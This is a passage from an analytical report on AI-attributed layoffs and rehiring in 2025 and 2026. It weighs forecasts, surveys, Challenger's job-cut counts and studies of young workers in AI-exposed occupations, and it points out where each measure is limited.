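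That conclusion is stronger than the comparison allows. Gartner compared how many companies had cut staff, and a company that dismissed five people counts the same as one that dismissed 5,000. Even if all 350 executives answered and were split evenly between high and low returns, the standard error of the difference would be about four percentage points, so the survey could easily miss a gap of six or seven points. Some cuts may also need more time to pay off. The survey does show that companies cut jobs despite poor returns.

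### Forecasts quoted as findings

In *Predictions 2026*, Forrester expects half of the layoffs attributed to AI to be "quietly reversed", with the jobs returning offshore or at lower wages. ITPro's *Analysts warn AI layoffs could spark a new wave of offshoring* quotes the report as predicting that low-paid people will do much of this work "under the guise of AI".

Gartner has made two forecasts, one about companies and one about workers. Human Resources Director's *When AI redundancies backfire* reports the first, that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed customer service cuts to AI will rehire people for similar work, perhaps under other job titles. A company that cut 500 people and rehired ten would count toward that half. In the second, Gartner expects that by 2029 employers will need to rehire 30% of the employees AI replaced, and one of its analysts put the share at closer to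 40% for large companies.

The two firms also disagree about what rehiring after a mistaken cut will cost. Forrester expects the jobs to come back with lower pay, while Gartner expects employers to pay more.

The best records of actual rehiring come from Visier, which sells software for analyzing staff data and has examined data on 2.4 million employees. About 5.3% of laid-off workers typically return to their former employer, according to People Matters' *Just 5% of firms profit from AI*, and in 2025 the rate was the highest since 2018. The article's headline also claims that the other 95% of firms "are quietly rehiring workers", but the Visier data do not show this.

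Visier's figure covers layoffs for any reason, so the rise might reflect companies that cut too deeply for reasons unrelated to AI. Visier also counts people who were rehired, while Careerminds asked companies about roles they had refilled. Careerminds found that 32.7% of companies had refilled between a quarter and half of the roles they cut, and 35.6% had refilled more than half. The average was therefore at least 26% of roles, about five times Visier's rate. Both figures could be right if most companies filled the roles with someone new. But Careerminds relied on respondents' memories of their own companies' decisions, a problem Visier avoids by using its customers' records.

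| Source | What the percentage counts | Figure | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester | Layoffs attributed to AI that employers will reverse | 50% | Forecast |
| Gartner | Companies that will rehire by 2027 after AI-related customer service cuts | 50% | Forecast |
| Gartner | Employees replaced by AI whom employers will need to rehire by 2029 | 30% | Forecast |
| Careerminds | Companies that refilled more than half of the roles they cut | 35.6% | Survey of HR staff |
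| Robert Half | Hiring managers whose organizations reinstated roles cut because of AI | 32% | Survey of managers |
| SHL | Employed adults who said AI replaced them and their employer asked them back | 16% | Survey of workers |
| Visier | Laid-off workers who return to the same employer | 5.3% | Staff records |

The figure from Robert Half, a staffing firm, comes from a July 2026 survey of American hiring managers. Bussewitz's Associated Press story *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* (2026) states that how common such reversals are "is hard to know", which may be the fairest summary of the question.

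### What Challenger's count records

Challenger, Gray & Christmas publishes a monthly count of the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. The firm has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025.

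The increase was uneven. The table divides the total into periods by subtracting each published running total from the next.

| Period in 2026 | Cuts attributed to AI | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| January to April | 49,135 | 12,284 |
| May and June | 52,608 | 26,304 |
| July | 10,970 | 10,970 |
| August to October | 8,688 | 2,896 |
| November | 20,992 | 20,992 |

October's figure was only 1,265, and November's was almost 17 times as high. The count follows the timing of company announcements, and a few large ones can dominate a month. In November, for example, Procter & Gamble gave AI as one reason for planning to have 20% to 30% fewer product supply employees by 2030. AI's ability to replace workers did not grow that much in a month, and the count was at its lowest in the autumn, when companies were releasing models that did far better on tests of paid work than those of the spring.

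Cuts attributed to AI make up about 21% of all job cuts announced so far in 2026, up from less than 5% a year earlier. Part of that rise comes from the fall in other cuts. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts total announced cuts at 692,510 through November, down 41% from 2025, with government cuts down 92%. If employers had announced as many cuts as in 2025, the same number of cuts attributed to AI would have made up about 12% of the total.

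Even if AI had caused all 142,393 cuts, they would amount to less than a tenth of one percent of American workers, a change too small for national statistics to show reliably. In November employers shed 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4% (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Neither number separates the effect of AI from that of interest rates, trade or anything else. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor data company Lightcast, says the data do not show AI replacing workers en masse (Human Resources Director, *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026). She is right about mass replacement, but the data would look much the same if AI had replaced a hundred thousand people.

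### Is AI an excuse?

Critics call it *AI washing* when a company blames AI for layoffs it would have made anyway. A company with falling sales has a motive to do this, because efficiency sounds better to investors than losing customers. Gartner's survey fits this view, because companies that got poor returns from the technology cut staff about as often as the others. The swings in Challenger's count also fit, since they look more like changes in how companies explain layoffs than changes in what software can do.

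In February 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that some companies were blaming AI for layoffs "that they would otherwise do", but that AI was also displacing workers. The records of companies such as Salesforce, where AI took over about half of customer conversations, support his second claim.

Some employers also have reasons to hide AI's role. Blaming AI for job cuts angered employees, so by the summer of 2026 several companies were denying that it had caused theirs. Challenger's count also leaves out jobs that disappear without an announcement, as when a company doesn't replace people who leave. Klarna shrank mostly this way, through a hiring freeze. The total may therefore be too high for some companies and too low for others, and no one knows whether the errors cancel out.

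In other cases AI is the real reason for a cut even though it does none of the dismissed workers' tasks. Microsoft and Meta have said they needed to cut staff to free up cash while they spend heavily on AI infrastructure. Andy Challenger, an outplacement executive, told CBS News that AI is taking the money for these roles whether or not it is taking the jobs. Such layoffs are not evidence that AI matches the workers who were dismissed.

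An outsider can at least ask a company which of the dismissed workers' tasks AI now does. Human Resources Director suggests that a plan looks like "plain cost cutting" if the company can't name the work it changes. This is a reasonable first test, but a company that passes it still has to show that the AI does those tasks well enough.

Surveys of employers in many countries point to a small loss of jobs so far. In a special survey attached to its Purchasing Managers' Index, S&P Global found that AI's net effect on employment over the past year was −5 points. An earlier survey had found the effect neutral or slightly positive. Companies expected a net effect of −2 points for 2026. Such a figure is normally the share of companies reporting more jobs minus the share reporting fewer, so −5 points does not mean that AI eliminated 5% of jobs.

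### Young workers in exposed jobs

Economists can avoid relying on what companies say by comparing employment across occupations according to how *exposed* they are to AI, meaning how many of their tasks AI could do. Three studies from 2026 do this, and all look closely at young people. If AI replaces beginners first, as the "junior engineer" label implies, the effect should appear among young workers. The HR staff in Careerminds' survey also named entry-level roles most often when asked which had suffered most.

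Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They did not find that AI was displacing workers across the economy.

A 19% gap is relative to a comparison group, so it does not mean that 19% of the exposed jobs disappeared. If employment in the comparison group had grown by 25%, the number of exposed jobs would be about where it started. If the comparison group had not grown, nearly a fifth of the exposed jobs would be gone. Both cases would worry a new graduate in an exposed field, but only in the second would employers have fewer young workers than before.

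The main rival explanation is that exposed occupations had other problems at the same time. Programming is among the most exposed, but technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, and American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Companies that had hired too many people would naturally stop recruiting beginners first. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) partly deals with this by using payroll records to compare jobs inside the same companies. A slump affecting a whole company can't explain the difference between its more and less exposed jobs. But a company may still have had too many programmers and enough accountants for reasons unrelated to AI.

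The Banque de France, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Both can be true because hiring changes faster than headcount. If ten people join and ten leave a firm of 100 each year, a 10% cut in hiring leaves it with 99 people after a year, a change too small to notice. Firms may also have hired more experienced people or offered temporary contracts instead. Each of these changes would hurt young applicants, but only some of them involve AI doing the work.

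Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else, perhaps a generally weak market for beginners, explains at least part of the drop. AI could also have had a smaller effect, and a country where companies adopt AI more slowly might show the same pattern later.

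The studies measure different outcomes in different countries, so counting those on each side can't settle which is right. Together, they make it plausible that AI has had a modest effect on young people in jobs exposed to it, and unlikely that it has had a large effect on total employment so far.

### When belief causes the cuts

Even if every study agreed that AI had reduced junior employment, this would not show that AI systems match junior employees, because employers who believe the claim can cut jobs without evidence for it. A bank that believes AI is as good as a junior analyst may stop hiring junior analysts before testing it. Economists would then record fewer young people working as analysts, and a seller of AI could cite the decline as proof of the claim that caused it.

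The surveys suggest that employers often decide on job cuts before they know what AI can do. In Orgvue's survey, 25% of leaders didn't know which roles could benefit most from AI, and 30% didn't know which were most at risk. More than half of the HR staff Careerminds surveyed said that a clearer understanding of what AI can do would have led to better-informed cuts. According to SmarterArticles, Gartner's Tori Paulman said that more than half of the firm's large clients had been given a savings target to meet through AI. Managers with such a target have to make cuts somewhere, even if the AI can't do the work.

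Rehiring is just as ambiguous. When Robert Half asked managers why they had reinstated roles, 40% said the work needed institutional knowledge that AI could not replace, but 39% cited increased business demand. Rehiring to serve more customers is not evidence that the AI failed. A company that replaced ten people and later refilled two of the jobs may have been wrong about those two and right about the other eight. If a company cut staff in 2025 because it relied on a weak model, rehiring shows that the older model fell short, but not whether the newest one would.
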